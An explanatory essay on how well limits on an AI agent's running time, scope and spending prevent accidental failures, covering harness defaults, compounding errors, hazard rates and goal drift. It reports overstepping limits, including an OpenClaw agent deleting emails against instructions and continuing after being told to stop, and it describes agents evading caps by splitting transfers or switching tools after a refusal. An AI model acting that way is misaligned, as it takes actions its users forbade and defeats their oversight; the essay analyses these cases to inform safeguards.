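# Which AI failures do limits on running time and scope still prevent?

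## What are duration and scope caps, and which failures count as accidental?

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. Companies use agents to repair code, reconcile accounts and look after cloud servers, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. Whoever runs an agent can limit how long it works, how much it spends and what it can access.

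These limits are blunt, in that a timer goes off whether the agent is about to finish its task or about to delete a database. How useful they are depends on the kind of failure. A timer will stop an agent that has misread an error message and keeps repeating the same useless request for hours. A capable system that is trying to evade a timer or a spending limit could plan around it, which is the usual objection to such limits.

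### The loop and its stopping points

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle as it runs inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final reply or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs any requested command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final reply. The prompt grows with every pass, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the prompt gets too long, the harness replaces the earlier part with something shorter, usually a summary, in a step called compaction.

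Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on its Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. On the first pass, the model runs the tests and three fail. On the second, it reads the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which pass. On the fourth, it writes a one-line report, and the loop ends. A limit of two passes would have stopped the run before the edit, while a limit of three would have cut off only the report, leaving the user with a repaired file and an error message.

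A step is one pass through the loop. Anthropic calls this a "turn", but Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the final reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls. A limit of fifty turns could therefore mean fifty steps under Anthropic's definition and thousands under Bolin's.

The harness regains control twice in each step. After the model requests a tool, the harness can refuse to run it. After the result comes back, and before the next query, the harness can compare its counters (steps, seconds, tokens, dollars) with their limits and end the run. Between these points it mostly waits. The agent software that Docker's *Budget* documents checks its limits between turns and won't interrupt a model call or a tool that is already running, so a run can exceed a limit before that call or tool finishes. There are also cruder stops: a single tool can have its own timeout,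 and the operator can shut down the machine. Stopping another program that is waiting for the agent doesn't stop the agent. AWS warns that when a workflow in its cloud stops waiting for an agent after 15 minutes, the agent keeps running until the harness reaches its own timeout.

### Caps on duration, scope and money

A duration cap limits the length of one run, meaning one continuous execution from instruction to stop. Operators measure this length in steps, conversation turns, tokens or clock time. A scope cap limits what the agent can reach or change, including the tools, files and networks it can use and the size of the payments it can make. A budget limits the money or metered resources that a run, or a group of runs, may use. A token limit can be either a duration cap or a budget, because tokens measure both how long a model has been working and what the customer will pay.

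Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a ready-made harness within a hosting service called AgentCore. According to AWS's *Observability and cost controls*, one invocation stops by default after 75 steps or 3,600 seconds (one hour). No token limit applies until the customer sets one. AWS's *Harness* adds that the agent may use every tool unless the customer supplies a list of permitted ones. By default, therefore, only the tools and permissions attached to the agent limit its scope. When a limit ends a run, the harness reports which one, using codes listed in AWS's *Get started*, so the operator can tell a finished job from one that ran out of time.

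The same service also has a longer time limit, which applies to the machine an agent runs on rather than to the agent's total work. AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists the maximum session as eight hours. According to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*, eight hours is the most a customer can set for the small virtual machines on which agents normally run, while a different kind of machine accepts up to 14 days. According to the same page, a session on either kind can resume on a new machine after the old one shuts down. For the ready-made harness, where eight hours is the top setting, AWS replaces the machine automatically. The 14-day option is for work that needs more than eight hours of continuous running, as InfoQ (2026) reported.

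By contrast, Docker sets no limits by default. Users can cap a run's dollars, tokens and working time, and anything they don't cap is unlimited. The time cap covers only the time the agents spend working, because a session also sits idle while a person reads and types. A budget covers every message in a session, and a new session gets a new budget. Anthropic's kit also runs until the model finishes unless the developer limits steps or dollars. Anthropic considers this fine for well-defined tasks but risky for requests like "improve this codebase".

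Two token caps set to the same number can stop a run at very different points. AWS counts only the tokens the model writes, while Docker also counts the tokens it reads. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the prompt, 200 of them written by the model. After fifty steps, the model has written 10,000 tokens and read more than 1.2 million, because it rereads the whole prompt at each step. A cap of 100,000 tokens would end this run at about step fifteen on Docker's count, but on AWS's count the run would have used only a tenth of the cap by step fifty.

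Duration and scope are also independent of each other, which an invented case in Barking Iguana's *Putting Brakes on an Autonomous Agent* brings out well. A finance team leaves an agent to reconcile 300 supplier invoices overnight. The supplier's website starts returning errors. The agent reads each error, decides that a slightly different request is worth a try, and goes round about forty times per invoice: 12,000 failed requests, an empty results table and a bill eleven times the usual. Forty steps fit comfortably inside AWS's default of 75, so the default cap never fires. The review afterwards turns up something else. The agent's permissions, written back when the storage folder held six test invoices, cover the whole folder, and the folder now also holds scanned employment contracts. A limit of ten steps would have saved most of the money. It would have done nothing about the contracts,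 which the agent could have opened on its first step. (The team's own first fix was a line in the prompt telling the model to give up after three failures. That is a request to the model, which can disregard it, and so no cap at all.)

### Accident, persistence and strategy

A failure counts as accidental if it does not arise from the system taking the cap into account. The invoice agent's failure is accidental because the agent would have sent the same requests under a limit of ten steps, a thousand or none, and the limit changes only how many of them go out.

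A persistent agent is a harder case. Anthropic writes that when the harness denies a tool call, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. Users mostly want the agent to try a different approach, but this could lead an agent that isn't allowed to delete a file with one tool to delete it with another. Such an agent isn't opposed to the limit and treats it as an ordinary error to work around. This persistence is probably a bigger problem for scope caps than for duration caps, because an agent can keep trying after a refused tool call but not after its timer expires.

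A strategic system models the limits on it and acts to get past them. It might split one large transfer into several that each fall below a threshold, or leave instructions for the next run.

These cases overlap. An agent that learns it has twenty steps left might save its notes so that the next run can continue the work. Engineers ask for this behavior. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, wants agents to reason about their budgets and, as money runs low, to simplify the job or negotiate for more. Yet the same notes could carry a task past a limit that somebody meant as final. A system that knows about a cap is strategic only if it uses that knowledge to get past the limit rather than to finish within it, and a log of its actions may not be enough to tell which. Training could blur the distinction further, because a model rewarded for completing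 tasks might learn a habit of working around refusals without having anything we would call a plan.

At least four distinct failures fall at the accidental end. In compounding errors, later steps build on an early mistake until decisions that each looked reasonable add up to a bad outcome, as Foster describes it. Drift is a gradual departure from the original instructions, goal or character as the run grows. Compaction can cause drift because, as Anthropic warns, a summary may not preserve specific instructions from early in the conversation. Runaway spending is the continued use of paid resources without progress, as happened with the invoice agent. Accidental escalation is an action more powerful than the task called for, taken because nothing prevented it. Foster distinguishes capability from authority, since being able to delete a database does not give an agent the authority to do so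 in pursuit of every goal.

### What a cap does to the expected loss

The basic account needs one line of arithmetic:

expected loss = failure rate × time exposed × damage per failure

A duration cap reduces the second factor and a scope cap reduces the third. If an agent fails an average of 0.02 times an hour and can do $10,000 of damage each time, the operator should expect 0.16 failures and a loss of $1,600 over eight hours. (If the first failure always ends the run, the chance of a failure is about 14.8% and the expected loss is about $1,480, a difference too small to matter at these rates.) Capping the run at two hours and cutting the agent's permissions so that it can do only $1,000 of damage per failure reduces the expected loss to $40.

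| Arrangement | Expected failures | Damage per failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of eight hours, wide reach | 0.16 | $10,000 | $1,600 |
| One run of two hours, wide reach | 0.04 | $10,000 | $400 |
| One run of eight hours, narrow reach | 0.16 | $1,000 | $160 |
| One run of two hours, narrow reach | 0.04 | $1,000 | $40 |
| Four runs of two hours in a row, narrow reach | 0.16 | $1,000 | $160 |

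In the last row, the job takes eight hours and the operator starts a new run whenever the old one expires, so the agent is exposed for eight hours again and the expected loss goes back up to $160. Renewal cancels the whole gain from the duration cap but leaves the gain from the scope cap untouched. Running the four runs side by side gives the same figure. AgentCore's replacement machines are a real example of renewal, since under this formula a session that resumes on a fresh machine after eight hours counts as one continuous session. A duration cap can still help under renewal if something useful happens between runs, such as a person inspecting the results or the new run starting without the old one's mistakes in its prompt. Otherwise the cap helps only when the extra hours would have been useless anyway, which is common enough with an agent that is stuck.

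The two caps also differ in the worst case, which averages don't show. The duration cap alone reduces the expected loss to $400, but a single failure in the first ten minutes still costs $10,000. The scope cap reduces the loss from that failure too. Foster makes a related complaint about ordinary resource limits. They act when a program exceeds them, and by then an agent may already have run up the cost or done something irreversible.

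A cap can also stop useful work, so expected loss is not the only thing to consider. In *Beyond Code Generation*, Bhati (2026) proposes choosing how much autonomy to give a software agent by taking a plan's expected value and subtracting its cost, its expected failure loss and the human attention it will need, each with a weight set by the organisation. Bhati offers this as a construct for others to test and provides no measurements to support it.

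The formula assumes that the failure rate is constant, that the damage from one failure doesn't depend on how long the run continues, and that the cap changes neither. Real failures can break these assumptions. If errors compound or instructions lose their influence, the hazard (the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far) may rise during a run, in which case four fresh two-hour runs are safer than one eight-hour run. The damage from runaway spending grows as the run continues, so a duration cap reduces the size of the loss as well as its likelihood. Accidental escalation may need only one step, so a duration cap may do little to prevent it. A persistent agent that is denied one tool by a scope cap may find a riskier one, in which case the cap raises the failure rate. A strategic system may have no steady failure rate to put in the formula, because it chooses when to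 act.

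## Does a shorter run stop errors from compounding?

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the job. Its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is then 0.99^n, which is 78% for 25 steps, just under 50% for 69, and 37% for 100. People usually mean something like this when they say that an agent's errors compound, and it makes short runs look good.

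But the job still takes 100 steps. If an operator splits it into four runs of 25, each continuing from where the last one stopped, all four have to succeed. The chance of that is 0.778 to the fourth power, which is 37% again, so the cap alone adds three interruptions without making the job more likely to succeed.

Making each step more accurate helps far more than shortening the run. Under the same assumptions, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates the longest job an agent can finish with probability s as ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the accuracy of a single step. An agent that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step job, and at 99.9% accuracy that rises to 693 steps. The paper also tested how many simple additions a model could chain in one go while getting the final sum right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached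 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432. By the same formula, GPT-5 made roughly one mistake per 10,000 steps. Real work is messier than addition, but errors compound much less as single steps become more accurate.

### What happens between the runs

Suppose someone checks the work whenever a run ends. For now, we also assume that the check is perfect and uses no resources, and that the operator can restart a failed run from the last good state.

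The job now always gets finished, but repeating failed runs adds steps. A 25-step run needs 1/0.778, or about 1.29, attempts on average, so each quarter of the job takes about 32 steps and the whole job about 129. Without the cap, the operator checks only at the end and has to repeat all 100 steps after any mistake, which takes 2.73 attempts on average, or about 273 steps.

Because real checks miss some failures, the table below assumes a check that catches only some of the failed runs. It also assumes that the check never rejects good work and that one missed failure spoils the whole job.

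| Failed runs the check catches | Four runs of 25: job comes out right | Average steps | One run of 100: job comes out right | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100 | 37% | 100 |
| Half | 59% | 112 | 54% | 146 |
| Nine in ten | 89% | 125 | 85% | 233 |
| All | 100% | 129 | 100% | 273 |

Whether the job comes out right depends almost entirely on the quality of the check. The cap adds a few percentage points and saves a lot of repeated steps. (The figures leave out the cost of the checks themselves, which limits how often it is worth stopping.)

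Good checks are hard to find. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes 2,620 runs by agents on long tasks, in which human annotators marked every step as right or wrong and identified the first mistake. Current models could not reliably do the same. An agent that rereads its own work may do no better. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cites a finding that models correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback don't reliably become more accurate and sometimes become less accurate. It also discusses a hypothesis that self-correction could become less effective as models improve, because stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, which are harder to self-correct. So having an agent review its own answer could be close to the top row of the table, while a good set of automated tests for code could be close to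 the bottom.

A mistake often leaves the agent off course and makes every later step worth less, rather than ruining everything at once. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell studied this problem in 2010 for imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert. They showed that if the program errs with a small probability ε per step in the situations the expert would meet, its total loss over T steps can grow with εT², so doubling the length of a run can quadruple the loss. This is because one error can take the program into a situation the expert never met, where it may keep erring until the end.

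The expected loss grows roughly with the square of the run's length because a longer run has both more chances to make a mistake and more steps left after it. If every step after the first mistake adds one unit of loss, a run of 100 steps with a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step has an expected loss of about 5 units. Four runs of 25 steps have a total expected loss of about 1.2 units if each new run starts back on course. Here too, the benefit depends on what happens between runs, because it disappears if a new run inherits the previous run's mistake.

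### Does the risk change during a run?

The analysis so far uses the same 1% risk at every step. If the risk changes during a run, a cap has an effect even without a check between runs, because each new run starts again at the initial risk. Restarting helps if the risk rises, makes no difference if it stays constant, and does harm if it falls.

Splitting a job into shorter runs can substantially raise or lower the chance of finishing it, depending on how the hazard, the rate of failure at a given moment, changes during a run. In survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, a standard model for changing hazards is the Weibull curve. It gives the chance of reaching time t without a failure as exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale. The hazard falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Suppose a single run finishes a job 37% of the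 time, and the job is then split into four equal runs, with a fresh start each time and no checks. The chance of finishing the whole job becomes 18% if k = 0.6, stays at 37% if k = 1, and becomes 61% if k = 1.5.

Researchers have disagreed about which of these describes AI agents. Their data come from METR, a research organisation that gives agents tasks of different lengths and plots how often each agent succeeds against the time a skilled person would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the hazard is constant. Each agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope. If it completes half of the one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of the two-hour tasks. On this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 of the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet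 were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. (These are minutes of human work. An agent may need much more or much less time on the clock, so a half-life of one hour doesn't translate into a one-hour timer.)

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found k below 1, which means the hazard rate falls over time, for every model. Most values were around 0.6, and the human testers' was about 0.37. The Weibull curve has an extra parameter, so a better fit alone proved little, but Ord was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. Ord also noted that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit about equally well but differ greatly at the extremes. The task length for 99% success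 is twenty times shorter on one than on the other, so these data can't be used to set a 99%-safe cap.

If the failure rate does fall as an agent runs, capping its running time can make failure more likely. The Effective Altruism Forum post *on economics of a s i agents* argues that splitting a long plan among several agents is strictly worse than having one agent retry, because each new agent starts again at the high initial failure rate.

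Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that METR's curves can't show a falling hazard, because they compare different tasks of different lengths and never follow one task as it goes on. Suppose that at every length half the tasks are easy, with a constant 1% chance of failure per minute, and half are hard, with a constant 10% chance. The agent would complete 63% of the ten-minute tasks. A single constant hazard would then predict 25% for the thirty-minute tasks, but the agent would complete 39%, and nearly all of those successes would be on easy tasks. Anyone who fitted one curve to these results would conclude that the hazard falls with time, even though it stays constant within each task. Ord himself had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

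Zhao proves more generally that a shallow enough curve of the type METR uses is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

If the hazard only appears to fall because of the mix of tasks, a cap that forces a restart doesn't raise it, since an easy task is still easy for a fresh agent. The drop from 37% to 18% and the forum post's argument both depend on the hazard falling within a single task.

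Running the same task more than once could show whether the hazard rises or falls during a run. The test compares how often two separate runs of the same thirty-minute task both succeed with how often one run of a sixty-minute task succeeds. If the hazard is constant and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at both lengths, the two rates match, because the agent faces sixty minutes of the same risk either way. If the hazard rises, the pair of short runs does better because it repeats the safer first half hour and never reaches the more dangerous second one. The same figures compare one long run with two capped runs with no check, which an operator would want to know about anyway.

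Zhao applied a version of this test to two public releases of METR's data. No model showed a clearly falling hazard, though Zhao calls this a failure to detect one rather than evidence against it. The results were more striking for the strongest models, which Zhao defines as those with an even chance of succeeding at tasks of at least 100 minutes. Runs that METR launched together might share a technical glitch, which could make the hazard appear to rise, so Zhao also compared only runs from different batches. In the older release, this comparison ruled out a constant or falling hazard at the 95% level for all five of the strongest models. In the newer release, the comparison was possible for five of the ten strongest models and ruled out a constant or falling hazard for three of them. When Zhao compared all pairs of runs but kept only the tasks whose length came from timing real people, the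 test did not rule out a constant or falling hazard for any of the ten.

The test assumes, and the data can't verify, that runs are independent of one another, that difficulty varies as much among long tasks as among short ones, and that an hour-long task behaves like a half-hour task continued for longer. If difficulty grows faster than the time a person needs, the same numbers could appear without any change in risk during a run. Zhao also discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and wrote the code, and takes responsibility for having checked the results. The results are weak evidence that the hazard rises during a run for some models, and there is still no good evidence that it falls. They give an operator little reason to expect a restart alone to help much, or to worry much that it will hurt.

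### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

METR's data record only whether a run succeeded. Sinha and colleagues measured accuracy turn by turn, on a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, whereas people usually get better with practice.

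To find out why, the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. This separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors. When the earlier answers were all correct, very large models were nearly perfect at turn 100, so length alone did them little harm. As the share of errors rose, their accuracy fell. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that models learn largely by predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes may well contain another.

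Here the hazard rises because the model sees its old mistakes, so a fresh run is the natural remedy. A model that saw only its most recent turns kept going for longer, and a shorter window worked better. Removing the old mistakes makes the next addition more likely to be right, but it doesn't correct a running total that is already wrong. The remedy also depends on the last total containing everything the next turn needs, and few real jobs are like that. When asked to recheck their earlier sums, the Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of context window, while Qwen3 models that reason before answering often made mistakes in the recheck itself.

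But reasoning before answering did remove self-conditioning. With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. If the agents that companies now deploy behave the same way, self-conditioning may be becoming less of a problem, which would weaken one argument for short runs. That is far from certain, because the experiment covered one family of models on one artificial task. Of the labelled failures from three more realistic benchmarks, the researchers judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning, although they admit that judging individual steps on such tasks is subjective.

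*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) gives broader figures, but they are harder to interpret. It tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks. Mean success was 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes, 50.5% on tasks of half an hour to two hours, and 52.1% on longer tasks. The paper argues that success falls faster than it would if errors were independent. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of the short tasks. If the half-hour to two-hour tasks involve about four times as many steps, independent errors would lower its success rate to 33%, but it scored 22.2%.

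The long tasks differ from the short ones in more than length. On coding tasks, a score that gives partial credit fell from 0.90 on the shortest to 0.44 on the longest, while on document tasks it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person most of an hour need only four to eight tool calls, so human time is a poor guide to how many chances the agent has to make an error. Khanal and colleagues also report that one model, GLM-4.5 Air, failed to complete even the first part of the task in 1% of its runs on short tasks and 25% of its runs on the longest. They take this as a sign that errors compound, but a simpler explanation is that the first part of a long task is harder.

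The experiment also limited each run to 120,000 input tokens and 50 or 70 steps (the paper gives both figures), and the software ended any run that kept repeating the same tool call. Some of the failures on long tasks may therefore be runs that these limits cut short.

### How early the first mistake comes

The timing of the first serious mistake could matter more to an operator choosing a cap than how the risk of a mistake changes from step to step, because a cap at step 50 can't prevent a mistake at step 5.

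Serious mistakes seem to come early. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by command-line coding agents. A model drafted the labels for each run, and two people reviewed and finalised them. In half of the failed runs, the agent had made the mistake that decided the outcome by step 7. By about step 12, half had passed the point after which the agent did not recover. It took until about step 16 for half to show any outward sign of trouble.

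Counting the successful ones, runs in this study averaged about 35 steps. A cap of ten steps would therefore typically end a failing run about three steps after the mistake, where an average run would have gone on for another 28. That is a real saving, and it leaves a little time for repair. But it also comes before anything looks wrong, so whoever checks the work at step ten has to find a mistake that hasn't yet shown itself. (The three medians come from separate distributions, and individual runs will differ.)

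Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. In the 88 runs where they could measure when the fault entered, the median was 18% of the way through. Many of these runs were only nine or ten steps long, so 18% is about the second step. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 41 runs, this evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but none of these responses removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief behind it, so it repeated the same loop with slight changes.

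These figures need some caution because a language model, Claude, did all the annotation, and no human has yet checked a sample. In the runs that had earlier human labels, Claude's choice of step was within one step of the human label 59% of the time. Claude also looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure, which favours early steps. Failed runs often continue long after the mistake, which makes it look earlier as a percentage of the run. The finding that no response removed the error is weaker than it sounds, because the sample contains only failed runs, and a run in which the agent removed its error would often have succeeded.

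*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) included successful runs, and its results are much more encouraging. Agents using websites and desktop software corrected 725 (52%) of the 1,403 errors recorded in 1,259 runs without outside help, often within a few steps. The rate was about 55% on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks, though the two sets of tasks involved different models. If the agent in the opening example corrected half of its mistakes, its chance of finishing 100 steps would rise from 37% to 61%. A very tight cap would also stop some agents just before they corrected an error.

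Not every agent recovers this well. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, later corrected only about 19% of its erroneous steps, as judged by a model. Recovery also seems to get harder as errors spread. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested whether agents could rescue a failed run by taking over partway through. A model trained on 8,577 successful rescues got better at recognising errors and partly repairing them, but still had difficulty recovering fully when it took over later in the run. This is probably the best evidence for stopping early, since a mistake is easier to repair when less work depends on it.

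A time limit usually reduces how far an error spreads, but much less often prevents it. The agent takes fewer steps that build on a mistake, and somebody can look for the mistake when the run ends. Whether a fresh run does any better depends on what it inherits. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 runs. In 56 runs the fault lay in the plan, the original instructions or the rule for when to stop, and a restart would have repeated it. They estimated that a rule for ending stalled runs could have caught the problem in 38 of the 95 runs, and that an independent judge who read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught it in 70. The estimate for stalled runs is plausible, given that one agent in a separate published run renamed the account it was using, sent a question to the wrong colleague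 and then waited 81 turns for a reply. All these figures are judgments about past records, and nobody has rerun the agents with the safeguards in place.

Operators should be especially careful about starting the next run from the agent's own notes. Khanal and colleagues gave their agents a scratchpad for recording useful observations during a run, and it helped none of the ten models on long tasks. A summary written at the end of a capped run could even do harm. The agent thinks its mistaken belief is true, so the summary may well keep that belief and leave out the evidence against it, which the agent never used.

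## Does a shorter run keep a model to its instructions and its character?

An agent can carry out every step competently and still do something its user never wanted. For example, it may delete something without asking, three hours after the user told it to ask before deleting anything. The usual explanation for this drift, that the model has forgotten what it read at the start, is incomplete. If forgetting were the only cause, shorter runs would be an obvious remedy.

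A model can drift from its instructions or character for several reasons, and forgetting is probably not the main one in recent models. Instructions can lose influence as more text follows them, and compaction can remove them entirely. A model also tends to continue patterns in its own recent behaviour, and a conversation can lead it out of the assistant character its developer trained into it. A duration cap can prevent losses from compaction, but it does much less to prevent a conversation from going wrong on the third turn.

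### Distance from the instruction

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how instructions fade. The researchers had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a model's context window. One copy's prompt might be "Always reply in French". The researchers then replaced the other copy's message in each round with a test question, perhaps about visiting London, and had a program check whether the answer was in French. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B, a Meta model from 2023, gradually stopped following its system prompt. It also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages.

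Li and colleagues observed that attention to the instructions and obedience fell together, and they hypothesize that the loss of attention causes the disobedience. When a model writes a word, it gives a weight to every earlier piece of text, and the weights add up to one. If it spread them evenly, a 200-token instruction would get 20% of the weight after 1,000 tokens and 0.2% after 100,000. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, the weight on the system prompt dropped sharply between the model's turns but stayed almost level while it was writing, which suggests that the number of exchanges mattered more than the number of words. The published curves come from one of the model's many attention heads, the components that assign these weights.

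*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of distance on its own. Its agents managed a fictional investment firm's share portfolio. The system prompt gave them a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. In the hardest version, the agent first had to maximise profit temporarily, then return to the emissions goal by itself while receiving emails and news articles that favoured profit. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted from their original goal afterwards.

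To test whether length caused the drift, the researchers replaced the whole profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token. This kept the instruction just as far back, with almost nothing happening in between. Drift was substantially lower on nearly every measure, and lengthening the message raised it only slightly, so distance alone caused little drift in these models.

Newer models still lose track of instructions on long runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that a model trained for this skill stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't specify whether the instructions gradually lost their effect or were left out of a summary. But if training can help models handle longer runs, a cap on run length that suits one model may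 be far too low for its successor.

### Continuing the pattern

The content of the profit phase seems to have mattered more than its length. In a second test, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced everything the agent had said and done with random strings. The agents drifted more as the amount of random text grew, and the models that drifted most tended to be the ones that had drifted most in the original experiment. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and they call the result suggestive. The result resembles self-conditioning, where a model with its own wrong sums in its context makes more of them.

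The run length that caused problems varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's investment decisions showed no drift in 240 runs, even with profit phases of up to 64 steps (more than 90,000 tokens). Its only lapse was that it sometimes failed to sell shares left over from the profit phase, as the other models did. A cap on run length based on GPT-4o mini's results would therefore have interrupted Claude for almost no benefit.

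Repeating earlier behaviour can also keep an agent on its assigned goal. In a simpler version of the experiment, the agent had one goal throughout and faced only the emails and news articles. When the system prompt merely stated that goal, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93 on a scale where 1 is complete drift. When the prompt added that this was their "one and only goal", they barely drifted over 30 steps. Arike and colleagues think the agents kept repeating their early, correct decisions. Restarting an agent in a case like this could do harm, because the fresh agent would face the same pressure without those decisions to copy.

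Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simpler version with GPT-4o mini and five newer models. The newer models showed practically no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and had each newer model take over, with the full record of GPT-4o mini's trading in the context window. Profit was still the goal in the system prompt. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further from it. With reasoning on, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to it. All the takeovers used the record of a single run, and a smaller experiment in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

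A model's own history can have the same effect. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions and changed nothing else. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude with reasoning usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably. So for some models, correcting an instruction mid-run may achieve nothing unless the operator also clears the history. This is probably the best argument for ending a run, since a fresh context window removes the history of pursuing profit and keeps the corrected instruction.

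A quick test before deployment won't show how long a model can run before it drifts. Menon and colleagues also gave the models a user message that directly contradicted the system prompt. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than the Gemini models or Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, even though it had been more prone to drift than they were in several of the longer experiments.

### Instructions lost in a summary

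In a case that made the news in February 2026, an agent apparently lost an instruction during compaction. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had connected her email to OpenClaw, a piece of agent software. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting messages in bulk. In a post reproduced by Simon Willison (2026), Yue explained that the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, which lost her instruction.

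Exactly what the agent did, and why, remains uncertain. Goldman says it deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The diagnosis is Yue's own, and another user suggested that the cause was leftover instructions to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replied that she had removed every such instruction she could find but might have missed one.

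Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after Yue told it to stop. She sent four messages in four minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", then ran to the computer to shut the agent down. Those messages were the newest text in the conversation, so they couldn't have been too far back for the model to notice or lost in an old summary. The model may not have received them in time, since some agent software holds a user's message until the current loop has finished.

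If Yue is right about the cause, her test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of successful testing couldn't show what would happen afterward. A cap that ended every run before its first compaction would have kept the real job within the conditions she had tested.

Longer caps give weaker protection. Suppose each compaction has a 95% chance of preserving a particular instruction. With a context window of 200,000 tokens, a run of two million tokens goes through roughly ten compactions, and the instruction has a 60% chance of surviving all of them. A run short enough to need only two has a 90% chance. (The 95% is invented, and a real summary might be more likely to drop an instruction that hasn't mattered for a while.)

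The harness can provide the same protection without stopping the run by restoring the instruction word for word after each compaction. This works only for text that the harness recognises as a standing instruction. Yue's request appears to have been an ordinary message in the conversation, which a summary can shorten.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes lapses over a much longer period. Two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw each had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer an open research question and write a conference paper. The agents acknowledged the rules on how long to spend exploring ideas and then ignored them. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, and one agent never got the paid review its instructions required. Kirgis and colleagues call this instruction drift and blame it partly on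 compaction.

A daily restart would have come too late for some of this. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The rules let a second agent approve an early end to the exploration, so it isn't clear how much of this was disobedience. The page limit is a different problem, because the agents read it at the start but didn't have to apply it until the end. A program that counts pages before accepting the paper would catch the mistake however long the run lasted.

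### Leaving the assistant character

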